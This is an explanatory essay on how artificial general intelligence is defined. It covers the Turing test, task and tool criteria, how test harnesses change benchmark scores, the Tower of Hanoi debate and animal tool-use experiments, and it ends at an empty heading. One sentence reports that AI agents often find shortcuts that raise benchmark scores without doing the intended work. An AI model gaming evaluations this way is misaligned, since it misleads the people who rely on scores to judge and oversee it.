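# How general intelligence is defined: tool use, tool making and task performance as criteria

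## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

Researchers roughly agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose abilities are broad rather than confined to one kind of task. They disagree about how broad and how good those abilities must be. Depending on the answer, AGI has existed for several years, is just arriving, or does not exist yet because machines still lack something essential.

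The opposite of general AI is narrow AI, which does one kind of task and may do it better than any person. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, and that one skill lets it draft a letter or find a fault in software, though nobody built it for either task.

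A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks breadth is enough and so dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first. They are discussing much the same machines but disagree about which property should count.

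### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that new technologies would set off an arms race, and one of them was AI that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Such systems would reason with general knowledge and would be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could do tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

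The people who popularized the phrase had not heard of that paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that the title was too provocative, because narrow AI is real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The term "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the makers of a strong chess player like Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

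Goertzel never thought the new name was perfect. He wrote that no real-world intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, arguing that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines because mental abilities trade off against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the restless, changing mind that lets them do so also makes them poor long-term planners. This is a good objection to the idea of a mind that excels at everything. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a person's abilities are broader than a chess program's, and the idea of AGI depends only on that kind of comparison.

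A comparison gives a scale, but someone still has to choose where on it "general" begins. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this choice always depends on values as well as facts. If only paid work counts, other kinds of work are overlooked, and leaving out physical tasks ranks mental skills above physical ones.

People need a definition for different purposes. Forecasters need one so that their predictions can be judged true or false. Companies have tied money to it. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* mentions a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft that depended on what happens if OpenAI reaches AGI. Governments refer to AGI in strategies and policies, so what these cover depends on what the term means. Anyone who studies the likely effects of AGI also has to specify what they mean by it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can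 do, chose a demanding definition for its overview *AGI*: AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert would, and complete complicated projects that last for months.

### Definitions, criteria and tests

A definition states what general intelligence is. A criterion is the property a system must have to count as generally intelligent, and a test is one way of checking for that property. Adulthood shows how the three can differ. Being an adult means, roughly, being mature enough to run one's own life. The legal criterion is reaching a certain age, often 18, and a doorman tests for it by checking an ID card. A reckless nineteen-year-old meets the criterion without fitting the definition, and a sixteen-year-old with a borrowed card can pass the test without meeting the criterion. Similarly, an AI system could meet a proposed criterion for AGI without being generally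 intelligent, or pass a test without meeting the criterion.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) offered no definition. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the usual modern form, known as the Turing test, the interrogator chats with one person and one machine and tries to pick out the person.

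In Turing's imitation game, only the machine's behaviour matters, not its materials or inner workings, and the typed conversation can cover almost any subject. Many accounts add a pass mark that Turing never set. As Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues note in *Who are you?* (2026), the well-known 70% figure was a forecast. Turing predicted that around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

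Turing also meant success in the game to be a sufficient condition for thinking, not a definition of it, Proudfoot explains in *The Turing Test* (2024). A machine that plays badly may still be able to think. Many philosophers doubt that success is even sufficient. Ned Block's counterexample is an imaginary machine that looks up each of its replies in a vast table and so would pass without thinking. Defenders answer that such a table is mathematically impossible in the actual world, and that Turing was asking about real machines.

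Machines now pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 students and online workers for five-minute conversations in which an interrogator wrote to a person and a program side by side. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which suggests they could usually spot a crude machine. GPT-5 has since passed a version of the test, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish.

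The model won 73% of its games when Jones and Bergen told it to play a slangy, introverted nineteen-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know much. With only a plain instruction to seem human, the same model won 36%. The instructions changed its manner but not its intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that a program cannot win on simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person the interrogator is also talking to. That is a fair point about humanlikeness, which is what they think the test measures. But the interrogators were mostly not looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Turing's own paper contains a hint of this, in an example where a witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957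 to 70764 and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred.

The length of the conversation may also matter. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide. The model was the older GPT-4, so the result is not directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's. Turing never said how long the game should last or how many rounds to play, so two careful researchers can agree on his criterion and still run tests that are not equally hard.

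### Tools and tasks as criteria

Conversation is one behaviour to judge by. The criteria in this debate look at three others.

Tool use means using something outside oneself, physical or digital, to reach a goal. A program uses a tool when it looks up a train time instead of guessing. Tool making means building or altering a tool that was not supplied in usable form. For example, a program that finds nothing on the computer to open an old file might write software that can. Task performance is measured by results, regardless of how the system achieves them, such as whether it can keep a small firm's accounts as well as a bookkeeper does.

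Most current definitions are based on task performance, but they differ on which tasks count. Some use paid work, like OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes as requiring systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others list mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and compare the machine with people on each. Still others are based on how quickly a system learns new tasks. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, treats learning as central and defines general intelligence as adaptation to an open environment with limited computing resources, where "open" means that the future may not resemble anything the system has encountered. Under this definition, a program could solve a thousand kinds of problem without having general intelligence, because its programmers could have put in every method by hand.

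### The vocabulary of testing

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. To do anything else, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something and return the result. For example, a model asked for the average age of a country's members of parliament might use a search engine to find their birth dates and then a code interpreter to calculate the average. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions like these towards a goal, seeing the result of each. Definitions of the word vary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes the model's control over its own process and its tools.

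During a test, software called the harness controls what information the model receives and retains, and what actions it can take. A model that scores badly in one harness may do well in another that lets it keep notes, so a score measures the model and harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart. These systems may still differ a good deal in ability, just as two adults who get full marks on a child's spelling test may differ as writers.

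Claiming that a machine does as well as people also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. This baseline can be surprisingly low. In earlier work by Jones and Bergen that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in only 66%. The choice of people matters too. In the later study, GPT-4.5 won 76% of its games against online workers and 69% against students at one university, who shared slang and lunch spots with the human witnesses and could ask about them.

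### Four questions for any criterion

Whatever property someone proposes as the mark of general intelligence, four questions bring out its weaknesses.

1. Can something without general intelligence pass?
2. Can something with general intelligence fail?
3. Can anyone measure it?
4. Does a pass still mean anything once developers train for the test?

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person but is not generally intelligent, so the answer to question 1 is yes. This is a problem for the simplest form of the task performance criterion. The usual remedy is to require many tasks, which leaves open how many. A calculator bundled with a spelling checker and a route planner covers three fields, each by a separate narrow method. If the bundle kept growing, most people would at some point begin to call it general, but Xu would still refuse because nothing in it learns.

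Chess does very well on question 3, because players have ratings and a match settles who is stronger. In 1948, Turing had even described a version of the imitation game restricted to chess, in which the interrogator might find it hard to tell the program from the human player. Chess does worse on question 4. A person's skill at chess may be evidence of memory or foresight, because nobody is born able to do only that, but when engineers build a machine for chess, its results are evidence about chess and very little else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same complaint to Scientific American about giving machines the bar exam, saying that a machine with a good score may be unable to do what a person with that score could do. Lassiter and Bent report that agents also often find shortcuts that raise a benchmark score without the intended work, and that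 evaluations seldom catch these shortcuts.

Question 1 also applies to tool use, because one kind of wasp pounds earth with a pebble. A definition that keeps tool use as a criterion but excludes the wasp needs a further requirement, such as choosing the right tool for an unfamiliar problem. That is harder to measure than whether an animal picked up a stone.

A person with paralysed hands is a useful test case for Question 2, which is easy to neglect. They cannot chip a flint or pass the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Their paralysis does not reduce their general intelligence, so a criterion that excludes them measures manual ability instead. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount a related objection from disability advocates, that standard intelligence tests ignore what disabled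 people can do within a broader social setting. Turing's game avoids the problem by allowing a go-between to relay the answers. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

Suppose the same person directs a robot arm by voice, and the arm makes the coffee. Most people would credit the person, which means counting a machine outside the body towards its user's abilities. They would then need a reason to treat a language model with a calculator differently.

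## Deciding whether tools count as part of the system

Before testing an AI system, a judge has to decide what counts as part of it. ChatGPT and similar products combine a language model with other software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, files where the model can keep notes, and a harness that connects them. The judge can test the model with as little of this software as possible (the bare model) or with all of it (the whole system).

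No test measures a model entirely on its own, because even the simplest harness determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, a leading model scored either 63% or nearly 100% on a well-known benchmark, depending on how much of that work it could see.

### The case for the bare model

The main reason for testing a model without tools is that a tool can hide a missing ability. The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

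Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *A Definition of AGI* around this worry. They test separately for the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people, because a system might get through a broader task by "compensatory strategies". They call such workarounds "capability contortions", and their two main examples concern memory.

Developers use very long inputs to make up for models' lack of long-term memory. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can now hold several books. For example, the model receives a company's code again at the start of each session instead of getting to know it over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, strains the model's attention and fails when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored zero for storing new long-term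 memories.

The other example is search. Language models sometimes make up facts, and a search engine reduces these errors by supplying real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think using search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, growing record of its own experience. Searching a company's private documents helps a little with the second weakness, but only where somebody wrote the experience down.

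In practice, a workaround may fail when the work changes. An employee who has spent a year in an office remembers that a certain client always pays late and allows for it without a reminder. A system that has to look everything up can do the same only if it first identifies the need to check the client's payment history.

This argument has a limit, though. If a system stored every conversation and always found the right one at the right moment, its employer would have little reason to care that it was searching rather than remembering. What would matter is how well searching substitutes for remembering, and a judge can test that, for example by telling the system something on Monday and giving it a task on Friday that requires that information.

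### The case for the whole system

People also work with tools. Employers judge an accountant on the work she does with a spreadsheet, and a firm thinking of replacing her with an AI product wants to know what the product can do with one. Testing the model without tools may measure a system that no customer uses.

Burnell and colleagues, whose protocol compares AI systems with people on ten mental faculties, recommend testing each system as a whole, "including any built-in tools or modules". Their reasons are mostly practical. Companies often keep the inner workings of their systems secret, the parts may be hard to separate, and a stripped-down model would not behave like the one people use. They add that the human brain has modules too.

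They also admit that counting the whole system is awkward, because a model would then become more intelligent when someone improved its harness, just as a person would by picking up a calculator. They would decide which tools to allow for each test, and would at least give the human participants the same ones. That makes the comparison fair, but the tool still hides the ability the test was meant to measure. If both the student and the machine may search the internet, the history test compares how well they search.

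#### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers accept that a tool can become part of a mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries, and he looks the address up. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

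Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, routinely consults it, finds things in it easily and trusts what he finds. The information is also there because he accepted it at some point in the past, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. An encyclopedia in a distant library would fail most of these conditions.

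Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that using a thing does not make it part of one's mind. In a later essay they joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is holding it. They also distinguish notebooks from memory. Written words have meaning only because people give it to them, but Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts have meaning of their own. Human memory also has quirks that paper lacks, such as keeping the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

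Clark's answer to the joke is that a single neuron doesn't think either, yet it is part of something that does. This seems right, so the pencil's failure to think proves little. The point about the quirks of memory is harder to dismiss if the question is whether Otto's notebook works like human memory, but it matters less for general intelligence, which need not copy human failings. Some language models do share one of these failings. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that they made better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle.

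A judge can use Clark and Chalmers's conditions to sort tools without settling where minds end. Notes that a system wrote, always has available and routinely relies on are more plausibly part of it than a search engine that returns other people's writing.

### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its new model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter.

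The adapter changed what the model could remember between moves. Before each move, a model like this writes out private reasoning, in which it might guess at a rule or plan the next ten moves. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, as OpenAI had explained five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began cutting the oldest part.

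OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, summarises the record when it grows too long instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The adapter that ARC Prize later used for GPT-6 Astra has the same two features.

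Other models show similar gaps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are its best in each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The setting changed its scores with the standard harness from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly mattered with the adapter, where the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. The standard run at the maximum setting also cost more, about $26,000 compared with $17,000 with the adapter, presumably because the model kept redoing work it had lost.

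#### What each score measures

The standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own visible notes and use the same interface as other companies' models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The adapter score measures how well the model plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

The adapter score seems more natural for a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered their reasoning between moves. The adapter gives the model no search engine, code interpreter or hints about the games. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, it is more like Otto's notebook than a library, because it returns the model's own earlier thoughts. The standard score's advantage is that nobody can raise it by improving the software around the model.

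The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The adapter accounts for the gap between the two scores, but it doesn't give every model a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%. Sol played the public games, which are somewhat harder than the unpublished ones ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize normally expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other. Most of the remaining difference between Sol and Astra must therefore come from the model.

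The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% on the standard harness, well above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, has GPT-6.2 first with 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

#### When a harness contains the answer

Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's thoughts. A programmer who has studied a game can write a harness that picks out the important objects on the screen and suggests a strategy. A high score then partly reflects the programmer's intelligence.

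According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that were made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company didn't develop for the benchmark and offers to all its customers. He grants that companies will then use different settings, and accepts this as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

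In an experiment with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for but 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. The gap shows why it matters whether tools count as part of the system. A judge can test any harness the same way, on tasks that its makers have never seen.

When a system has many parts, it is harder to tell how much of its score is due to the model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that uses an openly available model. While playing, the system tests guesses about the rules and keeps files of confirmed guesses, rejected guesses and scripts worth reusing. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices together, not any single component. A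 judge could not isolate the model's contribution by subtracting that of the other parts, because the files help only if the model records the right things in them.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, started an argument about a different tool, the code interpreter. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time to test models that reason in writing before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

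The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move without running any code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but its accuracy had collapsed by about ten. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to reason less, although they had room to write more. They failed at about the same size even when the researchers gave them the method for solving the puzzle.

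This last result suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the method, not in finding it. A single wrong move spoils a solution, so even a small error rate makes a long solution likely to fail. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, has a 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%, chance of getting all 1,023 moves right. With fifteen discs, the chance is practically zero. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

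The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, and they succeeded. He also pointed out that some of Apple's harder river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models lost marks for not solving them.

Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had got out of hand, and acknowledged mistakes in it. One of its arguments was that the models ran out of space to write their answers. This argument works for fifteen discs but is weaker for ten. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, which is about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, and Apple allowed 64,000. The objection about the impossible puzzles is stronger.

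Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) replied more systematically in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*. They gave models a code interpreter and a scratchpad for storing intermediate steps. Apple had found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the hardest puzzles. Song, Yue and Zhang found that, with these tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty.

Apple's test measured whether a model could follow a long procedure without a mistake, while the versions with code measured whether it could turn the procedure into a program, as a sensible programmer would. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may remember the program. Some long procedures are also hard to program. Handling a complicated insurance claim, for example, may take hundreds of steps that each need some judgement, and a model that loses its place after a hundred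 steps will do it badly.

Even the ability to follow a long procedure depends on the harness. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They told it the method, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies of the model vote on each move. No program worked out the moves, but the harness kept track of the discs and caught the errors, which the models in Apple's test had to do themselves.

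### A procedure for choosing and reporting tools

A judge can avoid most of these disputes by making a few decisions before the test and publishing them with the result.

1. **Decide what the score should show.** If the question is whether a system remembers history, a search engine would do the work that the test is meant to measure, so nobody should have one. If the question is whether it can do a bookkeeper's job, it should have the software that bookkeepers use.

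2. **Give people and machines matching tools.** This includes tools that people carry in their heads. A person remembers the last move without any software, so a model needs some way to do the same. The rule also works in the other direction. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in another harness where it could write and run code, but the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratchpad. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

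3. **Run the test both ways and publish both scores.** One run should use the minimal harness and the other the full system, with the same model, tasks and reasoning setting. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) does this in the simplest possible way, by printing GPT-6 Astra's result as "62.7 / 99.9". A large gap tells the reader that the result depends heavily on the surrounding software, and the judge should then find out which part of it made the difference.

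4. **Name the harness and list what it provides.** ARC Prize's testing policy is a good model. It keeps code execution and web search off by default, promises to declare any tools it does allow, and labels each ARC-AGI-3 result with the harness. The report should also give the cost and identify the set of tasks.

The full entry for GPT-6 Astra would read: "On ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, at maximum reasoning, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. It scored 98.6% with the provider adapter, which preserves reasoning between requests and summarises long records, at a cost of $17,332. Neither run included search or code execution."

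## What tool use and tool making show in animals and people

Humans and other animals both use tools, although people treated tools as the mark of the human mind long before they had machines to judge. The Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle, for example, called man a tool-using animal who is nothing without his tools. Researchers have spent decades working out what counts as tool use and how much thought it takes, and their experiments are good evidence on how far anyone can infer intelligence from tools.

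### Beck's definition of tool use

The most influential definition of tool use comes from Benjamin Beck's *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980), a catalogue of hundreds of cases. The definition has five conditions, each of which excludes some behaviors.

| Condition | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| The object is outside the animal's body | A crab crushing a snail with its claw |
| The object is not attached to its surroundings | A rat pressing a lever in its cage, or a monkey pulling up a vine to get the fruit on the end |
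| The animal uses it to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of itself, more efficiently | A chimpanzee carrying a stick about and doing nothing with it |
| The animal holds or carries it during use or just before | A chimpanzee climbing on a box that somebody else left under the fruit |
| The animal is responsible for orienting it properly and effectively | A fleeing monkey knocking down branches that happen to put off its pursuer |

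Some of these distinctions look arbitrary. An animal that breaks an egg with a stone in its hand counts as using a tool, but one that breaks the egg on a fixed rock does not. *On animals and tools* (Oxford University Press, 2012) points out that the forces may be identical.

St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, describe cases that Beck's definition gets wrong. Suppose a chimpanzee finds a researcher's hat and puts it on. This meets the definition, because the chimpanzee has changed its own condition with a loose object that it held the right way round, but few people would say it had used a tool. Or suppose a crow uses a hook on a string to lift a bucket out of a tube. If someone has tied the other end of the string to the tube, the hook is no longer loose and so isn't a tool by Beck's definition, although the crow is doing much the same thing with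 it.

Beck, Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup revised the definition in 2011. An attached object now counts as a tool if the animal can manipulate it, so the crow's hook qualifies. They also dropped the word "just", so the animal no longer has to handle the tool immediately before using it.

St. Amant and Horton propose a different definition, in which an animal uses a tool either to act on something physically or to affect the flow of information. For example, a wild gorilla once tested the depth of a pool with a stick before wading in. The gorilla used the stick to learn about the pool, not to change it. A language model's search engine is a tool in much the same sense.

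*A Tool for Every Job* (Crain, Giray and Abramson, 2013) compared ten published definitions of tool use and found no condition that all ten share. It also reviewed 100 publications on tool use, which used 18 different definitions in total. Fewer than half of the publications stated clearly which one they were using. Researchers can therefore easily choose a definition that suits the animal they study, which makes it hard to compare a claim about an octopus with a claim about a crow.

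Beck deliberately left the animal's thought processes out of his definition. That is sensible for a catalogue of behaviour, since nobody can see an animal's thoughts, but it means an animal can meet the definition without understanding what it is doing.

### Using a tool without understanding it

The wasps that pound earth with a pebble meet all five of Beck's conditions. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005), which introduces AI researchers to animal research, describes these wasps as unable to learn. That may underestimate them, but the pounding looks like a fixed routine, and a programmer could build a similar one into a robot.

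Monkeys are more flexible. Visalberghi and Trinca (1989), in *Tool Use in Capuchin Monkeys*, put food inside a clear horizontal tube and gave four capuchins some sticks. Three of them pushed the food out without any training. The researchers then made the task harder by requiring the monkeys to combine or alter the sticks first. The monkeys always got the food eventually, but they kept making many mistakes from trial to trial. In a similar experiment, a monkey had a bundle of reeds that was too thick for the tube. It correctly unwrapped the tape that held the reeds together, but then tried to push the food out with the tape.

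Chimpanzees also make mistakes when they use tools. Daniel Povinelli's *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) reports a long series of experiments on seven young chimpanzees. In one, they could get a piece of fruit that was out of reach by poking a rod through a small hole, but only one end of the rod was narrow enough to fit. That end was also easier to hold. The chimpanzees all held the rod by it, which left the wrong end facing the hole, and they failed. They apparently chose the end that was comfortable to grip without considering whether the other end would fit.

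#### The tube with a trap

These mistakes suggest that an animal can use a tool without knowing why it works, but they don't prove it, because people who understand tools make mistakes too. In 1994, Visalberghi and Limongelli tried to test understanding directly in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*. They added a hole with a trap under it to the middle of the tube and placed the food to one side. If a monkey put its stick into the end farther from the food, it pushed the food safely out. If it used the nearer end, the food fell into the trap. Each of the four capuchins had 140 attempts, and only one learned to use the farther end.

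Even that monkey might have learned only a habit, such as always using the end farther from the food, rather than that food falls into holes. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the trap works. To tell them apart, the researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything. An animal that understands the trap no longer has a reason to avoid it and might use either end, while an animal with a habit will carry on as before.

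With the trap inverted, the successful capuchin carried on as before, and so did the one chimpanzee in Povinelli's group that had mastered the task. She used the far end in 39 of 40 attempts. Fragaszy and Mangalam (2020), in *Folk Physics in the Twenty-first Century*, note that she didn't always follow even this habit. When the experimenters had already put the stick in one end, she pushed it, whichever end it was. Povinelli concluded that chimpanzees know a lot about what they can see but little, if anything, about invisible causes such as gravity.

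The inverted trap can't show that an animal fails to understand holes. Avoiding a harmless trap has no disadvantage, so an animal that understands the trap has no reason to change its behaviour. When psychologists gave ten university students a similar task, the students avoided every working trap that they could. When the traps were harmless and the food was nearer one end, they still used the far end in 36 of 40 attempts, which moved the food a shorter distance. By the original test's criterion, this would count as evidence that the students did not understand holes.

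#### Better tests of understanding

*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes an experiment in which a habit has a disadvantage. Rooks, relatives of crows, had to pull food along a tube with two traps. One trap had a black disc at the bottom and caught the food, and seven of the eight birds learned to avoid that trap.

The researchers then gave the seven birds two new versions of the task, using two traps that had been harmless before. One trap had a disc at the top, so food slid across it, and the other had no disc, so food fell straight through. In the first version, the researchers plugged both ends of the tube. The food could only come out by falling through, so the rook had to pull it away from the disc. In the second, they lowered the tube onto a shelf. Food that fell through got stuck, so the rook had to pull it towards the disc. A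 bird that had only learned to avoid or approach discs would get one version right and the other wrong. One bird solved both versions, and the other six did no better than chance on either.

One chimpanzee also passed both versions of an equivalent test. The researchers suspected that the tool itself was causing trouble, so the chimpanzees moved the food with their fingers, through holes in the front of a box. All eight learned to avoid the trap in this simpler form. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use* (2009) reports that adding a tool made a large difference to whether chimpanzees could solve the problem, so a test that required a tool did not show all they knew. The practised chimpanzees also quickly solved a new apparatus with a different size, shape and colour, while all but one of the beginners failed it in 150 attempts.

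Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, argues that no experiment of this kind can show that an animal has a concept such as gravity. An animal with the concept would also need to know how visible things behave, for instance that food drops through gaps, and that knowledge alone is enough to solve the task. Boesch (2020) objects that five of the seven chimpanzees in the original experiments were hand-reared orphans and the other two had been separated from their mothers after their first year, so the experiments may show little about chimpanzees that grow up in the wild.

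Povinelli's point is hard to rebut as an argument about whether chimpanzees think about gravity as people do. It matters less for judging general intelligence, which depends mainly on whether an ability carries over to unfamiliar problems. Some of the chimpanzees passed a test of this with the new apparatus.

### Man the toolmaker

Tool making seemed to separate people from animals more reliably than tool use. In 1778, James Boswell told Samuel Johnson that he liked Benjamin Franklin's definition of man as a tool-making animal. Johnson replied that many a man never made a tool, and that a man without arms could not make one. This is the same objection as the person with paralysed hands, and there is no good answer to it if Franklin's definition applies to each person separately.

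The idea that tool making defines humans persisted into the twentieth century. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson described intelligence as the ability to make artificial objects, especially tools for making other tools, and to vary them without limit. He suggested calling our species *Homo faber*, man the maker. The British anthropologist Kenneth Oakley titled his 1949 book on early stone implements *Man the Tool-Maker*.

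In 1960, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees in what is now Tanzania fishing for termites by pushing stems into a mound and pulling them out covered in insects. Sometimes the chimpanzees first stripped the leaves off a twig, which made it a better tool. When Goodall told her mentor, the fossil hunter Louis Leakey, he answered that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human.

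#### Köhler's apes

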